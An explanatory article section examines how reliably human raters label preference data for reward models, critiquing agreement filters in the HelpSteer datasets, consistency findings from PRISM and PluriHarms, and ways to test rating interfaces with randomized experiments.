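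Simpler filters have a similar problem. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, three to five people normally judged each pair of answers on a six-point scale, from one being much better to the other being much better. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues kept the three most similar judgments and dropped the 10% of tasks on which even those three were far apart. This raised weighted Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, from 0.489 to 0.843. Removing the tasks with no overall winner raised it to 0.878.

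Agreement was bound to rise because the researchers had selected the labels that agreed. If five people flip coins to choose between A and B, at least three will always match, and keeping three matching labels would produce perfect agreement from random choices. The filter may still have removed many mistakes, but the higher kappa can't show how many.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of filter on a newer dataset. They acknowledge that strong disagreement may mean that annotators missed something important or that the task was too subjective. A developer might reasonably drop both kinds of pair to get clean training data, but the reward model would then learn little about the questions on which people really differ.

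Repeats can help separate unusual taste from noise. A rater who often disagrees with the majority but makes the same choices when comparisons are repeated probably has a different taste or follows a different shortcut. The table shows how five invented raters would do on each test.

| Rater | Clicks on the left | Same choice when sides swap | Typical time | Weight from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
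| Guesses | 50% | 50% | Short | Low |
| Always clicks left | 100% | 0% | Short | Low |
| Always picks the longer answer | 50% | 100% | Short | High if many others do the same |
| Careful, with weak preferences | 50% | About 63% | Normal | Moderate |
| Careful, with unusual taste | 50% | 100% | Normal | Low, or counted in reverse |

Response times are the only way to detect a rater who always picks the longer answer, and that rater could avoid detection by waiting before choosing. Developers can also check whether a rater favours longer answers more strongly in fast labels than in slow ones. A large difference would suggest that the rater is using length as a shortcut, though people may also decide quickly when the longer answer is clearly better.

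### How consistent are raters in real preference data?

In a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, paid participants wrote their own prompts, talked to chatbots and scored the answers during the conversation. They took 70 minutes on average, according to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). For the second dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues asked 100 people to score the same 150 prompts, rather than a chatbot's answers, from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful).

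Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms includes deliberately repeated items, so Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

Many of those differences could be reasonable. Of the 136 PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the other 71, the person may have liked one answer better. The overall rate in PRISM is also uncertain. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, the researchers counted 43,933 similar pairs and found that 55% were inconsistent. They don't clearly explain why this set is so much larger than the original 683.

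The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other. In one of those four, the first prompt asked how a school records its pupils' grades, and the second asked what personal details it keeps about them. People rated the second 23 points more harmful on average, as the researchers expected.

The other three pairs give a better test because a researcher judged that both prompts in each pair asked for the same thing. The scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for ways around a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version. However, only one researcher judged which prompts were equivalent, and one reactor prompt scored 15 points higher than the other on average, so some people may have noticed a difference that the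 researcher considered unimportant. In a separate survey, two of 15 people (about 13%) gave clearly different scores to reworded versions of the same content.

The strongest evidence of instability comes from 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person scored the same answer to the same prompt from the same model twice. The two scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by likely cause.

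| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | An accurate answer about burying a geocache scored 89 and 15 |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Problem with the measurement | 4 | A chatbot that only repeated the user's question scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | A chatbot's agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

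The researchers selected these 44 cases because the scores differed, so we can't use them to estimate how often people contradict themselves. For that, we would also need to know how many identical answers got similar scores.

Identifying the causes also takes judgment. The researchers classified all 18 cases of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they could not think of a reason to have a preference about them, so the link between small talk and non-attitudes is partly a result of their method. They also looked for preferences about the answer alone, but people were scoring it in the middle of a conversation. One person scored "You're welcome!" and a few friendly words at 100 on one occasion and 50 on another, and may have been scoring the advice that came before it.

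### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues' best-known result is that removing inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of majority verdicts. This result comes from PluriHarms and uses a different measure of inconsistency. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random groups of the same rater's scores. They classed raters as inconsistent if their scores varied almost as much within themes as across them.

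This measure can penalize careful people. Li and colleagues wrote the prompts on each subject to range from harmless to dangerous. If a person gives 5 to a question about how to protect private data and 95 to a request for help stealing it, their scores will vary widely within the privacy theme. Someone who rates every privacy question about 80 and every finance question about 20 will look much more consistent, although they may have paid less attention to each prompt.

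To see how the raters affected the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five people for each prompt and checked whether most of them scored it above 50. Compared with draws from all the raters, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew from the more consistent half and on 11 when they drew from the less consistent half. The paper gives a figure of 18.6%, but 17 of 150 prompts is 11%. Adding the 11 brings the share to about 18.7%, which may explain the published figure, but the paper doesn't show the calculation.

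Some verdicts would probably also have changed if the researchers had removed a random half of the raters. Li and colleagues aimed to draw 64% of the prompts from the middle of their harm scale, where a few raters can easily change the majority. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report a comparison with a random half, so we can't tell how many of the changes were due to inconsistency.

The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, so removing the other half made the group stricter. This would improve the data if the stricter raters were right, but otherwise it would only exclude more permissive raters. Traits such as age, education and politics did little to predict who was inconsistent, so developers could not easily screen out such raters in advance.

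Ghafouri and colleagues did not retrain a reward model in this study, and they say it is still an open question whether filtering or reweighting raters in this way would produce a better one.

### Is it just inattention?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation that the inconsistency comes from people not paying attention. They point out that the inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and among those who respond consistently to unambiguous items. They add that it depends on a prompt's wording and subject, whereas carelessness alone should affect all prompts about equally.

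The details of PluriHarms partly support them. Li and colleagues excluded eight people who failed any of three attention checks. The remaining 100 gave clearly harmful prompts an average score of 92 and clearly harmless ones an average of 7, so most must have been reading. But the typical person spent 65 minutes on the task, and three checks can't rule out lapses in between. Careless ratings are also harder to spot on borderline prompts than on obvious ones. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute some of the inconsistent scores in PRISM to people not reading carefully.

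The ratings in PluriHarms are far from pure noise, though. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to predict people's scores on a scale from zero to one. Its average error was 0.19 when given examples of the same person's earlier ratings, compared with 0.25 when given the group's combined ratings. A person's earlier ratings wouldn't improve the predictions if people had scored everything at random. Part of the improvement may come from simple habits, such as giving high scores to everything, but those habits are stable too.

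Inattention is therefore probably one of several causes. Reminders might help people who have stopped reading, but they can't help people who have no opinion about a greeting.

### Testing the interface itself

None of these methods can show that an interface caused bad labels. A leaderboard may make people careless, or it may attract people who were careless to begin with. To measure the interface's effect, developers need to randomly assign raters to an engaging version or a plain one.

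*HelpSteer3-Preference* shows why random assignment matters. Annotators from Scale AI often rated one answer "better" than the other, while annotators from another company, Translated, more often chose "slightly better". The companies may have trained their annotators differently, but Translated's annotators also judged different prompts, in languages other than English, so Wang, Zeng and colleagues could suggest explanations for the difference but couldn't tell which was right.

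In a fair test, both groups would see the same pairs of answers with the same instructions, and each answer would be randomly placed on the left or right. Anyone who came back would see the same version of the interface as before. Developers would mix in some repeated pairs and some gold items, which have known correct answers, and record everyone who quits. They should also change only one interface feature at a time.

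The test might produce results like these invented ones:

| Measure | Plain page | Page with points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on gold items | 88% | 93% |
| Same choice on repeated pairs | 74% | 80% |
| Labels preferring the shorter answer | 55% | 46% |

The page with points appears to have made people more accurate and more consistent, but it also reversed the overall preference from short answers to long ones. A developer who checked only accuracy and consistency would miss the reversal and adopt the page. A change in how often people guessed can't explain the reversal, so the points may have changed how people judged the answers or driven away people who preferred short ones.

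The first comparison each person makes can help separate these explanations, because few people will have quit by then. If the two groups differ on their first labels, the page probably changed people's choices. If they differ only later, developers should check who quit, though the points may also take time to affect people.

Detecting small differences requires many raters. If people choose an answer 60% of the time in one version and 55% in the other, developers need about 1,500 labels for each version, ideally each from a different person, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A voting site with millions of visitors could collect them quite easily.

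The experiment can show that a page changes people's preferences, but not which version of the page records the preferences a developer wants. To investigate, developers could show people some of their earlier choices again, with plenty of time and a plainly worded question, and see which version's choices they stand by. Developers could also train a separate reward model on each version's labels, using the same number of labels for each. They should then test both models on judgments from a third group of raters who used neither version, because a model tested on labels from its own version would score higher for learning that version's quirks.
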